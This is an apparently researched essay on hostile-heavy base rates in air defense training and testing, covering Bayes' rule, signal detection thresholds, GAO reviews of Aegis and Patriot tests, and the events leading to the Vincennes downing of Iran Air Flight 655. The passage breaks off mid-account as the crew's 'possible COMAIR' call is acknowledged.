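# Hostile-heavy base rates in air defense training and test scenarios

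## Base rates, thresholds and false alarms

Air defense crews train on scenarios full of attacking aircraft and missiles, but nearly all the aircraft they track on duty are friendly or civilian. It is still unclear how much this training shaped what crews expected to see when an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and when Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet in 2003. The same question now applies to software that learns to recognize targets from examples.

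Any answer leans on some elementary probability, which is easier to follow with a picture of the crews' work in mind.

### From radar echo to missile

Aegis is the U.S. Navy's shipboard combat system, which first went to sea on the cruiser USS Ticonderoga in 1983. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025) divides its work into four steps. First, a radar detects an object. Software then merges data from several sensors into a track, a single object that the system follows and shows to the crew with a label. Next, operators pick a weapon while a second program computes the timing and point of interception. Finally, the ship fires. The sequence can take seconds. An Aegis ship defends both itself and the ships around it, and *Aegis Modernization Program*, a summary by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, also lists submarines and surface ships as targets.

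Patriot is a land-based air defense system. According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a battery has one radar, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted control station, the only part with people in it during an air battle. The battery labels each track friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown or hostile. The computer uses values and weights that operators enter before the battle, so they have made part of the judgment about what counts as hostile before the first aircraft appears. It then puts the most threatening targets in a queue. One operator starts and monitors engagements, and a second makes sure that the battery does not engage friendly aircraft.

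A person must authorize each shot when a Patriot battery is in semiautomatic mode, but in automatic mode the battery fires unless a person stops it, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley is an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years.

In both systems, an ordinary radar echo gives an object's position and movement but not its allegiance. To determine allegiance, crews rely heavily on IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study of friendly fire for the U.S. Congress, covers the method in its chapter *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (fratricide here means killing one's own side by mistake). In the Mark XII system, an interrogator pointing the same way as the radar sends pulses at 1.03 gigahertz, and the transponder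 replies at 1.09. The spacing of the pulses determines which question, or mode, the transponder answers. Airliners answer one mode with a code that identifies the flight and another with their altitude. Military aircraft also have Mode 4, which is encrypted so that an enemy cannot easily trigger or fake the exchange.

A valid Mode 4 reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. Jamming can block the exchange, and many allied aircraft did not carry the Mark XII. Several American pilots also told the study's researchers that they had switched off their transponders over Vietnam because they feared a query would give them away.

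### What a "hostile" call is worth

Suppose a very good crew calls 99% of hostile tracks hostile (hits) and fails to do so for the other 1% (misses). It also calls 1% of friendly tracks hostile (false alarms), where "friendly" includes civil aircraft.

In a training scenario with 100 hostile and 100 friendly tracks, a crew that calls 99% of hostile tracks and 1% of friendly tracks "hostile" makes 99 correct "hostile" calls and one wrong one. The predictive value of the call, which is the share of "hostile" calls that are right, is therefore 99%. Suppose the same crew then meets 4,000 friendly tracks for every hostile one, roughly the ratio that the Defense Science Board (2005) gave for the Iraq war of 2003. It now makes an average of 40 false alarms for every 0.99 correct "hostile" calls, so the predictive value is 0.99 ÷ 40.99, or about 2.4%. The predictive value fell because the base rate,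 the share of all tracks that are hostile, dropped from 50% to about 0.025%, while the crew's skill stayed the same.

The general form of this arithmetic is Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in odds:

odds of hostile after the evidence = odds of hostile before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the track is hostile, divided by its probability if the track is friendly. For the crew's call, it is 99% ÷ 1%, or 99. If the odds that the track is hostile were even before the call, they are 99 to 1 after it. If they were 1 to 4,000 before the call, the odds after it are still about 40 to 1 that the track is friendly.

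The same reasoning applies to a silent transponder. Suppose, for illustration, that hostile aircraft never give a valid reply and that 5% of friendly aircraft fail to. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 20. If hostile and friendly aircraft are equally common, the odds are 20 to 1 that a silent aircraft is hostile. If there is one hostile aircraft for every 4,000 friendly ones, the odds are 200 to 1 that it is friendly. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* argues, without numbers, that where the United States dominates the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is likely to be friendly, so a missing reply will probably not justify firing.

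### Where to set the threshold

In practice a crew can trade its 99% against its 1%, though both have been treated as fixed so far. Signal detection theory describes this trade. It combines the crew's clues about a track, such as course, speed, altitude and IFF replies, into one number that is higher when the track looks more like an attacker. In the standard version, set out in Landy's *Signal Detection Theory*, the numbers for friendly tracks follow a bell curve around a low average, and those for hostile tracks follow a bell curve of equal width around a higher one. Mistakes happen because the curves overlap.

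Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence above which the observer says "hostile". Hits and false alarms both increase as the criterion drops and decrease as it rises. Moving the criterion doesn't change d′, which only better sensors, data or skill can improve. The crew in the example has a d′ of about 4.65, and its criterion is halfway between the averages, 2.33 standard deviations above the friendly one.

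Halfway turns out to be a poor place for it on watch. To see why, take a single track and compare the two possible answers. If the crew says "hostile", its expected cost is the probability that the track is friendly times the cost of a false alarm. If it says "friendly", its expected cost is the probability that the track is hostile times the cost of a miss. (Each cost means how much worse the mistake is than the right answer would have been.) The crew should say "hostile" when the second product is the larger. Put Bayes' rule into that comparison and rearrange, and the best rule is to say "hostile" when

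likelihood ratio > (friendly tracks per hostile track) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Landy calls the right-hand side β. With the two bell curves, the best criterion is d′/2 + ln(β)/d′ standard deviations above the friendly average.

With 4,000 friendly tracks per hostile one and both kinds of error weighted equally, β is 4,000 and the criterion rises from 2.33 to 4.11. Hits fall to about 71%, and false alarms to 2 per 100,000 friendly tracks. Although this criterion misses more than a quarter of hostile tracks, it produces only about 0.4 mistakes for every hostile track and 4,000 friendly ones, compared with about 40 for the halfway criterion.

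A missed object may be carrying a bomb, so a miss is usually worse than a false alarm. If it is 100 times as bad, β drops to 40 and the criterion to 3.12. The crew then detects about 94% of hostile tracks and raises 9 false alarms per 10,000 friendly tracks. Roughly four out of five of its "hostile" calls are wrong, even though it is following the best available rule. Under that rule, it should call a track hostile whenever it puts the chance of that above about 1%.

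The table also shows what happens if the crew expects the wrong ratio. In every row, the true ratio is 1 to 4,000 and d′ is 4.65.

| Ratio the crew expects (hostile to friendly) | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Hits | False alarms per 10,000 friendly tracks | "Hostile" calls that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 | 99% | 100 | 2.4% |
| 1 to 4,000 | 1 | 71% | 0.2 | 90% |
| 1 to 4,000 | 100 | 94% | 9 | 21% |
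| 1 to 1 | 100 | 99.95% | about 910 | 0.3% |

A wrong expectation of how many tracks are hostile can cause many false alarms. If two crews both consider a miss as bad as 100 false alarms, but one still expects the even mix of hostile and friendly tracks in a training scenario, that crew will call 100 times as many friendly tracks hostile as the other.

A false alarm alone does not prove that a crew had the wrong base rate in mind, because the rule contains only the product of the odds and the cost ratio. A crew that expects even odds and counts both mistakes equally sets β at 1. A crew that knows about the 4,000 friendly tracks but considers a miss 4,000 times as bad as a false alarm also sets β at 1, and would make the same call on every track. A low threshold can therefore be rational when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. A false alarm can also come from poor sensitivity, or from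 bad luck with a sensible threshold.

Armed forces do weigh the consequences of each kind of error when they set thresholds, though not with this formula. The Office of Technology Assessment's general chapter, *Avoiding Fratricide*, contrasts two rules of engagement. Navy fighters protecting an aircraft carrier in wartime treat an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can show that it is friendly or at least no threat, because a single attacker that gets through can disable the carrier. Interceptors defending a large area presume that an unknown aircraft might be friendly, because an intruder that gets past them still faces the next layer of defenses. In the study's sketch of total losses, losses are lowest at an intermediate level of caution. Beyond that level, added safeguards against friendly fire lead to more deaths from enemy action than they prevent from friendly fire.

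Fear, like a valuable target, lowers the threshold for firing. *Avoiding Fratricide* reports that in air defense training, the crews of the shortest-range weapons made the most identification errors. A Vulcan gun crew cannot engage a jet until it is almost overhead, and by then the choice feels like "us or them". Anti-radiation missiles pose a similar threat to a Patriot crew because they home in on the battery's radar emissions.

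The chapter also reports that in exercises, a unit that "hostile" aircraft had just attacked was much more likely to judge the next airplane hostile than a unit that friendly aircraft had just overflown. Nobody taught the gunners to do this. They could have been revising their estimate of the base rate after each encounter, but fear would fit the pattern just as well, and the chapter suggests that a heightened sense of threat may explain such habits. Separating the two explanations requires a comparison in which the consequences of errors stay the same and only the frequency of targets changes. Laboratory experiments since 2005 have tried to do this.

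Expectations also matter more when the evidence is weaker. The odds enter the formula for the criterion through ln(β)/d′, so a smaller d′ magnifies their effect. An observer with a d′ of 2 would get 84% hits and 16% false alarms at the halfway criterion. But if friendly tracks outnumber hostile ones 4,000 to 1 and both kinds of error are equally bad, this observer does best by calling nearly every track friendly, and so catches fewer than one hostile track in a thousand. A mistaken idea of the odds is therefore most likely to decide a case when the data on the screen are thin or contradictory.

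The direction of these effects is much more reliable than their exact size. A rate of 2 false alarms per 100,000 depends on the far tail of a bell curve, and there is no particular reason to expect real tracks to follow the curve that far out. Real errors also repeat. For example, a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder fails every query, so repeating the query adds almost no information.

### Per aircraft, per track, per alarm

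The figure "one in 4,000" also needs a unit, because "base rate" can mean three different things, and people arguing about Patriot and Aegis easily switch from one meaning to another.

The Defense Science Board's ratio compares some 41,000 coalition sorties with nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, so it is a rate per flight. No crew saw that ratio on its screen, because one airplane can cross the sectors of many batteries and give each of them a track, while a battery facing a quiet sector may see very little. The board estimated that with 60 Patriot units in the field, the possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. Some tracks correspond to no real object. Hawley describes one in 2003 that the system reported as a ballistic missile and that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The base rate per displayed track therefore depends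 on radar coverage and equipment faults as well as traffic.

Another measure, the rate per alarm raised, is the share of "hostile" labels that belong to real enemies. For the machine's own labels, this is their predictive value. Hawley's count for 2003, in which two of 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, comes close to this measure but covers only the alarms that ended in a launch. The public sources do not give the number of alarms that crews reviewed and dismissed.

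The same two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 flights, one per million or fewer possible observations, or nearly one in five engagements. All three figures are accurate, but the second could make the system seem extremely reliable and the third could make it seem dangerous.

The rate per alarm matters most to an operator deciding whether to believe a label, because it is the starting point for any further check. It is also the rate operators learn most directly from practice. If the machine had the running example's rates, labeling 99% of hostile tracks and 1% of friendly tracks "hostile", operators in a scenario with equal numbers of each would find 99 of every 100 "hostile" labels correct and have little reason to question one. On watch, with 1 hostile track for every 4,000 friendly ones, the same machine would produce about 40 wrong "hostile" labels for each right one. A crew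 might not notice the change soon, because if only a handful of tracks crossed its sector each day, it could wait weeks for its first alarm. It would then still trust the label as much as it had learned to in training.

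## The attacks Aegis and Patriot were designed and tested for, to 1988

The Navy and the Army built Aegis and Patriot for wars in which hostile aircraft and missiles would arrive in large numbers, and they mainly tested whether the systems could shoot them down. It is much harder to find out how the test crews handled friendly and civil aircraft, partly because the government removed most details of the targets from the public reviews.

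### Massed raids on fleets and armies

The Navy wanted Aegis to counter saturation attacks, which use more missiles than the defenders can engage at once. Defense Media Network's *Aegis Air Defense System at Thirty*, by the naval historian Norman Friedman, explains why older ships were easy to saturate. Their missiles homed in on radar energy reflected from the target, so a separate radar had to stay pointed at each target until the missile arrived. A ship had room for about six of these radars at most, and usually carried fewer. The Aegis radar steers its beam electronically, so it can search the sky and return to each target often enough to track it.

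*The Politics of Developing the Aegis Combat System, Pt. 1* (Hone, Smith and Easton) reports that an analyst at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory was modeling future attacks on the fleet as early as 1958. The Navy's first attempt at a defense, Typhon, was meant to track 20 contacts at once, but its radars were heavy and unreliable and used a lot of power, and the Secretary of Defense canceled it in 1963. In October 1967 an Egyptian boat sank the Israeli warship Eilat with two Soviet-designed missiles. According to Defense Media Network, the sinking made the Aegis program more urgent. By 1975 the Soviet navy also had the Backfire bomber, which could carry several types of anti-ship missile.

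An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1980) ranked a short-range attack as the worst danger to a carrier group, except perhaps for massive, coordinated long-range air attacks that might saturate its defenses. It argued that a large short-range attack could come only as part of an all-out Soviet first strike. A cruiser's crew would probably have seen few airliners in such a war.

The Army expected Patriot to face a massed Warsaw Pact air attack in Europe. In *Results of Production Testing Should Be Considered Before Increasing Patriot's Production* (1983), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for Congress, described Patriot as the new main defense against aircraft at medium and high altitudes. At a congressional hearing around 1980, a speaker tied the Army's air defense plan, including Patriot, to the U.S. commitment to NATO. Patriot crews could expect more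 friendly aircraft than a ship under attack in mid-ocean, because NATO planes would be using the same airspace. The Army clearly planned for them, since it assigned one of the battery's operators to protect friendly aircraft.

### An automatic mode made for nuclear war

Patriot's automatic mode came from a much more one-sided scenario. An engineer at one of the main contractors told Hawley that the rules for that mode came from Safeguard, the first working American defense against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once a person gave permission to start, Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle.

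Hawley considers that a reasonable choice for a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where commanders would accept a very high risk of mistakes. He does not discuss base rates, but apart from decoys and debris, the share of hostile objects Safeguard would have faced must have been close to 100%, because hardly anything friendly would have been falling toward American missile fields during a nuclear war.

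Patriot operates much lower, in more crowded and ambiguous airspace, where it is easier to misclassify a track. Hawley worked on studies of the system from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in January 1984. Some people in the Army wanted crews to use automatic mode routinely. The studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because its rules were too "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or unclear cases. The mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, and operators had few points at which they could influence an engagement as it developed.

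Under the first tactical guidance, crews were not to use automatic mode. The Army kept the mode anyway, because Safeguard had made it available and some Cold War emergency might call for it. (Crews did use it in 1991, against Iraqi ballistic missiles.) Hawley was writing three decades later, after his own warnings had no effect, and he does not give the studies' data. Still, his account suggests that by 1984 some people in the program knew that rules written for missiles from space might not classify aircraft safely.

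### Drones, simulators and scores

In an operational test, military crews use a weapon in conditions meant to resemble combat. Such a test is different from crew training, so its scenario does not show what other crews practiced. But the services used target drones for both, and the drones were often poor imitations of the enemy.

GAO's *Better Planning And Management Of Threat Simulators And Aerial Targets Is Crucial* (1983) described the shortages. Of 84 test programs planned for 1982 to 1987, at least 60 might not have the electronic simulators they needed. Existing simulators covered 61% of enemy surface-to-air missile radars but none of the jammers that enemy aircraft or ships carried. Patriot needed a fast, high-flying drone called Firebolt, which would not enter production until after Patriot's tests. No drone could properly imitate a supersonic missile skimming the sea, so the Navy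 was about to deploy the Ticonderoga without having shown that its Aegis system could stop such a missile.

The Pentagon replied that its testing was adequate, if not complete, because it combined live tests with simulations. GAO was not persuaded and cited the Sparrow air-to-air missile, which the Air Force had tested against unrealistic targets and which missed more often than it hit when first used in Vietnam.

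By 1981, the Navy had tested a partial Aegis system aboard a test ship and at a land site in Moorestown, New Jersey, according to GAO's *Opportunities for Improving Management of the Navy's Aegis Cruiser Program*. GAO's *Status of the CG-47 Cruiser and DDG-51 Destroyer Shipbuilding Programs* (1983) found that the Navy had not adequately completed operational testing before it commissioned the Ticonderoga.

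*The Politics of Developing the Aegis Combat System, Pt. 2*, by Hone, Smith and Easton, recounts that the cruiser's software then failed in trials in April 1983. Critics in Congress kept up the pressure after a second round of trials in September, and the Secretary of the Navy ordered a "fully challenging test series", which took place near Puerto Rico in April 1984. The head of the Navy publicly praised the results. In this account, the dispute was about whether Aegis could detect and destroy attackers, and mistaken identity does not come up.

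### What GAO found in 1988

By then GAO had been criticizing operational tests for years. Its *Weapon Performance* (1986) reviewed 63 reports issued since 1970 and counted 32 cases of unrealistic testing and 27 of limited or missing test resources.

GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) examined six weapons in more depth, chosen from ten candidates. One was the Aegis air defense system for the new DDG-51 destroyers. No DDG-51 would go to sea until 1990, so GAO mostly examined earlier tests on Aegis cruisers and at Moorestown. For every weapon, GAO asked the same questions about the planning, execution, realism, analysis and reporting of the tests. It judged the tests by the Pentagon's rules and compared the enemy forces in each test with those in official threat assessments.

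All six tests put too little realistic stress on the equipment, and five put too little on the people. Four used unrepresentative operators, mostly "golden crews" with unusual skill or experience. GAO had enough information to judge the enemy forces in five tests, and it found significant problems in all five. Some of these forces were technically weaker than the Soviet ones, and some were too small, which Chelimsky (1988) calls "low threat density" in *Weapons Testing*, her unclassified testimony to Congress on the review.

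GAO also found that some tests had targets that were "more plentiful" than the weapon would meet in combat. The two findings are compatible for a ground-attack missile, which has to hit targets and survive enemy defenses, because a test can have too many targets and too few defenses. For Aegis, however, the targets and the threats are the same objects. GAO marked both findings as significant problems for Aegis, but the public version omits the explanation.

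The Navy appendix discloses more about what the crews knew in advance. In the tests at sea, drones flew toward the cruiser and the crew tried to shoot them down. Before each test that involved electronic countermeasures, aircraft dropped chaff, a material that confuses radar, and then left the area, which showed the crew roughly when and where to expect the attack. Crews also received intelligence notices and could see a list of test events that gave the time to within six to eight hours. The list named the aircraft that would launch the drones, so a crew could work out the type of drone. Because of safety rules, the drones could come only from one predictable part of the range.

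The Navy's testers replied that these warnings did not matter because Aegis can run fully automatically. That doesn't help in judging whether a crew can identify an unexpected contact, though it may be a fair answer about whether a missile will hit a drone.

The scoring was also loose. The plans for the DDG-51 set no numerical standard for success against air attack, only a "qualitative assessment". The testers said they would never have enough missiles and drones for valid statistics in every scenario. Small samples are a real limitation, since a ship that hit ten drones out of ten could still have a true hit rate as low as 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But as GAO noted, testers can still set the level of performance they want in advance, even with a small sample.

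Simulated engagements at Moorestown gave meaningfully different results from live engagements at sea, although DOT&E had told Congress there was an "excellent correlation" between the two.

The choice of denominator could also make a weapon look more effective. In tests of the Army's Aquila reconnaissance drone, operators detected 23% of the groups of moving targets in the areas assigned to them, 31% of those in the areas they actually searched, and 42% of those that passed through the camera's view. The Army based its overall conclusion on the 42% figure.

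GAO concluded that the tests were inadequate for judging whether the six weapons would work in combat, and that the results tended to look better than combat results would. It acknowledged that cost, time and safety made some of the problems unavoidable.

### Easy tests and missing aircraft

Two complaints about these tests are easy to confuse. One is that the tests were too easy because the attackers were too few or too simple. The other is that the tests included too few friendly and civil aircraft to show whether a crew would fire at one by mistake.

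The GAO reports strongly support the complaint that the tests were easy, but they offer almost no direct evidence about friendly and civil aircraft. In the public text on Aegis, GAO mentions friendly aircraft only as support for the ship or as part of the test setup, and does not mention civil aircraft. So much of the text was deleted that this does not prove the tests lacked aircraft that the crew should leave alone, but none of GAO's 11 questions about realism covered whether a test included them. GAO finished its field work in March 1988, about four months before the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, so its questions reflect what auditors thought was important before the shootdown.

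Fixing the easy tests by adding attackers could have raised the share of hostile tracks. In a test with ten hostile and ten friendly tracks, for example, adding 30 attackers would make the raid more realistic but raise the hostile share from 50% to 80%.

GAO objected to the advance warnings because of the loss of surprise, but the warnings also told crews which contacts were very likely to be hostile. If a contact appeared at about the expected time and in the expected direction, the crew had good reason to assume it was the drone, however many friendly aircraft were flying elsewhere.

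The Aquila test shows how testers and auditors thought about bystanders. The Army did not have the training area at Fort Hood to itself, and vehicles that had nothing to do with the test kept driving through it. The drone's operators reported them as targets. The Army separated these reports from the rest of the data, and GAO complained that the stray vehicles had still muddied the detection rates and that planners should have anticipated the problem. Neither seems to have treated them as a chance to measure false alarms. (Some may have been military vehicles that looked just like the intended targets, in which case the operators' mistake was an understandable one.)

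There is also some evidence that exercises included friendly aircraft. McCloskey's *APL Sea Duty with the Surface Fleet* describes a large 1986 fleet exercise in which the Aegis cruiser Yorktown tracked dozens of aircraft playing both friendly and hostile roles. The attackers flew from a naval base and the defenders from an aircraft carrier. For five days before the live firing, the crews practiced simulated shots while tracking scores of real planes on radar.

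So at least one Aegis crew practiced with friendly aircraft on its screens. McCloskey, who worked for the laboratory that led the experiment, does not give the proportion of friendly to hostile aircraft or mention civil traffic. The experiment tested whether the Yorktown's radar data could help other ships hit a drone. At a planning meeting, one participant insisted that someone verify the range was clear before the ships fired. That precaution protects bystanders but also removes aircraft that a crew might misidentify.

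The Ticonderoga had already been near other kinds of traffic on its first deployment. According to Hone and colleagues, an officer later wrote that a light plane had approached the ship undetected off Beirut. A lone light plane was very different from the raids Aegis was designed for, although if the officer was right, the failure was one of detection rather than identification.

### The case for threat-rich tests

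The Navy had good reasons to fill its tests with attackers. It could not learn how Aegis would handle a massed raid by watching peacetime traffic, and live targets were scarce. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Staged a War, but the ‘Enemy’ Was Left Sitting* describes a 1989 exercise in which the Aegis cruiser Antietam was supposed to face two obsolete Talos missiles, but there was a launch failure. Some of the ship's officers said that the old missiles sometimes barely got off the ground. With so few targets, the Navy had good reason to use them in the hardest attacks it could stage, particularly after the sinking of the Eilat had shown how much damage two missiles could do.

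A high share of hostile tracks also makes statistical sense for measuring the hit rate. At the earlier example's ratio of 4,000 friendly tracks to each hostile one, a test with ten drones would need 40,000 friendly tracks, which would add nothing to the estimate. This approach is sound as long as nobody assumes that a "hostile" call will be right as often on watch as in the test.

But a test cannot measure false alarms without friendly tracks, and it needs many of them to measure the rate well. If a crew makes no false alarms on 300 friendly tracks, its true rate could still be about 1%. With 4,000 friendly tracks for every hostile one, that would mean 40 false alarms per hostile track. Showing that the rate is below one in 4,000 would take about 12,000 friendly tracks with no false alarms, even if each track were an independent trial.

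Ordinary air traffic costs nothing to track, and a crew can practice with its missiles switched off, so the price of drones does not explain why that test was left out. Moorestown, where the Navy held Aegis tracking tests in 1986, is a few miles from Philadelphia, so many airliners were probably within radar range. GAO's public text gives no score for how well the operators identified them.

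## The Vincennes crew and Iran Air Flight 655, 1987 to 1988

A year before the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, another American crew in the Persian Gulf made the opposite mistake. Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking merchant ships in the Gulf, where the Navy kept warships. On the evening of May 17, 1987, an Iraqi jet approached one of these warships, the frigate USS Stark.

Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, recounts that an American radar plane reported the jet about 200 miles away and the Stark's radar picked it up at 70 nautical miles. When the jet was 43 nautical miles away, the radar operator noticed that it had locked its fire control radar onto the ship, and he asked to send a warning. The officer in charge told him to wait because the jet might still change course. The pilot fired one missile from 22.5 nautical miles and another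 from 15. The crew broadcast its first warning when the jet was about 12 nautical miles away. Both missiles hit, and 37 sailors died.

In signal detection terms, this was a miss. The Stark's sensors had worked, but the crew wanted more evidence before it acted.

The main source on the Vincennes is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), the report of an inquiry by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, with comments from his superiors. In his comments, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explains that the rules of engagement changed after the attack on the Stark to make clear that commanders "do not have to be shot at before responding" and that they had a duty to protect their ships. Orders for the Gulf added: "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

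The rules still required positive identification before a ship fired, unless an aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. But the orders also warned that the most serious threat was a suicide attack, probably by a craft that behaved normally until the last moment. A crew that takes this warning literally can hardly rule out any aircraft as a threat. If attackers imitate airliners well, an attacker is almost as likely as a real airliner to show an airliner's route and transponder code, so the likelihood ratio of this evidence is close to 1. The decision then depends on the base rate of attackers and on the harm each kind of mistake would do.

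### What the crew practiced

On April 20, 1988, the Navy pulled the Vincennes out of a fleet exercise and ordered it to the Gulf, chiefly to counter Iran's shore-based Silkworm missiles. Fogarty's report lists the crew's training since the previous October, and most of the entries involve attacks. In February the crew rehearsed an escort mission against Silkworms, terrorist aircraft, small boats and swimmers. In April it practiced against air strikes on the fleet, more Silkworms and fast patrol boats. In the Philippines in May it successfully fired two missiles and defended the ship against a mock strike by 17 aircraft. It also completed three exercises on the rules of engagement.

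Because the ship left early, the crew missed two further exercises that ships bound for the Gulf normally completed. Even so, the ship had the Navy's top readiness ratings, and Fogarty judged the crew adequately trained. None of the crew had been in combat aboard the ship.

The strike exercise in the Philippines is the best evidence that the crew practiced among harmless aircraft. The 17 attackers flew among numerous other aircraft, including normal air traffic near Clark Air Base, and the crew had to tell them apart. However, the fuller version of the report says, in a sentence the Pentagon cut from the public version, that the crew relied mainly on Mode 4, the encrypted military query. Mode 4 can identify American planes, but it cannot distinguish an Iranian airliner from an Iranian fighter, because neither would answer.

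*Iran Air Incident*, an August 1988 article in the Los Angeles Times, cited officials who said the crew's drills had included a hostile aircraft approaching through skies that also held commercial flights. But an officer who had recently commanded an Aegis cruiser in the Gulf said the Navy's preoccupation with a war against the Soviet Union had not prepared sailors well for a place where possible attackers mingled with peaceful traffic.

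The two accounts are compatible. A drill with one attacker among several airliners teaches a crew to find the attacker, but if every drill contains an attacker, the crew never practices the case in which there is none. The public record does not establish whether the Vincennes crew ever had a drill in which the right answer was to leave every aircraft alone.

During the voyage from San Diego, the crew also played "What If?" games, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Precedent for Airbus's Approach*. The games drew on reports from ships that had already served in the Gulf, so the crew trained for mines and for an attack like the one on the Stark. They paid little attention to the case of an unidentified aircraft flying in a commercial air lane but away from its center, because no earlier ship had reported serious trouble with one.

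The training was therefore hostile-heavy in the tasks the crew practiced. It is unknown whether it was also hostile-heavy in the strict sense of having more hostile tracks than friendly and civil ones. Fogarty counted the attackers in one exercise, but nobody published a count of the other aircraft.

### Warnings about fighters

The Vincennes crew reached the Gulf in late May, about a month after a battle there. In that battle, on April 18, American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms, and Iranian F-4 fighters took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force shared with airlines. The crew of USS Wainwright fired on and damaged an F-4 that kept approaching despite repeated warnings.

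On June 18 the American task force in the Gulf told its ships to expect more aggressive behavior from the F-4s. A week later Iran moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas. The F-14 is mainly an air-combat fighter, and the task force called the move an increased threat to allied aircraft. But other messages described Iranian efforts to adapt planes for attacks on ships. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, notes that no intelligence showed Iran had fitted F-14s with missiles for this purpose, although analysts considered it possible.

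Commanders also warned of Iranian action over the July 4 weekend. By then an F-14 had flown a patrol from Bandar Abbas every day for eight days. On three of the last four mornings, the patrol had begun at about 10:30 local time. On July 3, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from the same airport at 10:17.

A standing task force order required crews to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". An airliner from Bandar Abbas got the same label as a fighter, so the label could not help anyone tell them apart, even though it looked like a finding about the particular aircraft. After the shootdown, General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, directed that the order be corrected.

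The crews had much less information about airliners. The briefing for arriving ships described civil traffic as "very complex but ordered" and told crews to be concerned about aircraft that departed from the normal pattern, but it did not cover particular routes or schedules. The task force first sent out airline schedules on June 28, five days before the shootdown. The advice about abnormal aircraft also has a base rate problem. Oman's air traffic control center handled at least 1,775 airline flights in one week that July. If 1% of them were late or off course, a crew watching them all would see about 18 suspicious but harmless airliners a week.

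### Three base rates on watch

Fogarty's report contains enough figures for a rough estimate of the mix of aircraft that crews in the Gulf encountered, but the estimate depends heavily on which aircraft one counts.

Across the region there were about 254 airline flights a day, from the Oman figure. Between June 2 and June 15, Iran flew 25 two-plane fighter patrols from Bandar Abbas, or nearly four fighters a day. On those numbers, about 98% or 99% of the aircraft were airliners. (The airline count comes from a week after the shootdown and covers a larger area than one ship could watch, while the fighter count covers one airport.)

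The numbers of airliners and fighters were much closer at Bandar Abbas itself. The report lists ten civilian flights for July 3, but repeated flight numbers and departure times suggest only six takeoffs. With six airliners and four fighters a day, an aircraft leaving the airport had about a 60% chance of being an airliner. Flight 655 was the only airliner scheduled before 12:40 that day.

The third figure comes from radio challenges, in which a crew asked an aircraft to identify itself or turn away. From June 2 to July 2, ships of the task force issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. A sailor judging from these challenges alone would have put the odds that a challenged aircraft was Iranian military rather than an airliner at about 60 to 1. The count covers every ship in the force, and USS Spruance issued the most challenges, so the Vincennes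 crew's experience may have differed.

| Aircraft counted | Airliners as a share of airliners and Iranian military aircraft |
|---|---|
| All flights in the region | about 98–99% |
| Takeoffs from Bandar Abbas | about 60% |
| Aircraft that crews challenged by radio | under 2% |

Crews challenged aircraft mostly because they looked threatening, so the last row partly reflects the crews' skill at recognizing airliners. The row also doesn't measure how often aircraft attacked. The report records no Iranian air attack on shipping between February 2 and July 3 apart from the fighting of April 18. If none of the 125 challenged military aircraft was attacking, the share of attackers among such aircraft was probably below 2.4%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

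July 3 was unusual, however, because the Vincennes was already in a gun battle. The only recent precedent was April 18, when Iranian fighters took off during the fighting. One case is too few to estimate a rate, but it gave the crew good reason to expect aircraft. Iranian F-4s did leave Bandar Abbas on July 3, half an hour after the airliner.

### Seven minutes on July 3

The battle began with a group of Iranian gunboats challenging merchant ships. At about 9:45 one of the boats fired near the Vincennes's helicopter; Cox describes ten machine gun rounds ahead of the helicopter. Captain Will Rogers took the cruiser toward the boats at high speed and crossed into Iranian waters. At 10:13 the Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery opened fire.

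The cruiser's radar detected Flight 655 at 10:17, just after takeoff, 47 nautical miles away. An operator labeled it "unknown assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. The identification supervisor, who handled transponder queries, checked the airline schedule but did not recognize the flight. Cox blames this on the dark control room, confusion over time zones and the airliner's 27-minute delay.

The airliner answered queries in Mode III, which both airliners and military aircraft use, with code 6760. At about 10:20 the supervisor saw a reply in Mode II, which only military aircraft use. Its code was 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal network, and another operator put the label "F-14" on the large display in front of the captain. A colleague queried the track again and got only a Mode III reply, but the label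 stayed on the display.

Rogers's air warfare adviser told the task force commander that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and that the ship intended to fire at 20 nautical miles. The commander agreed but told the crew to warn the aircraft first. Shortly afterward, an officer who saw the aircraft's altitude rising stood up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

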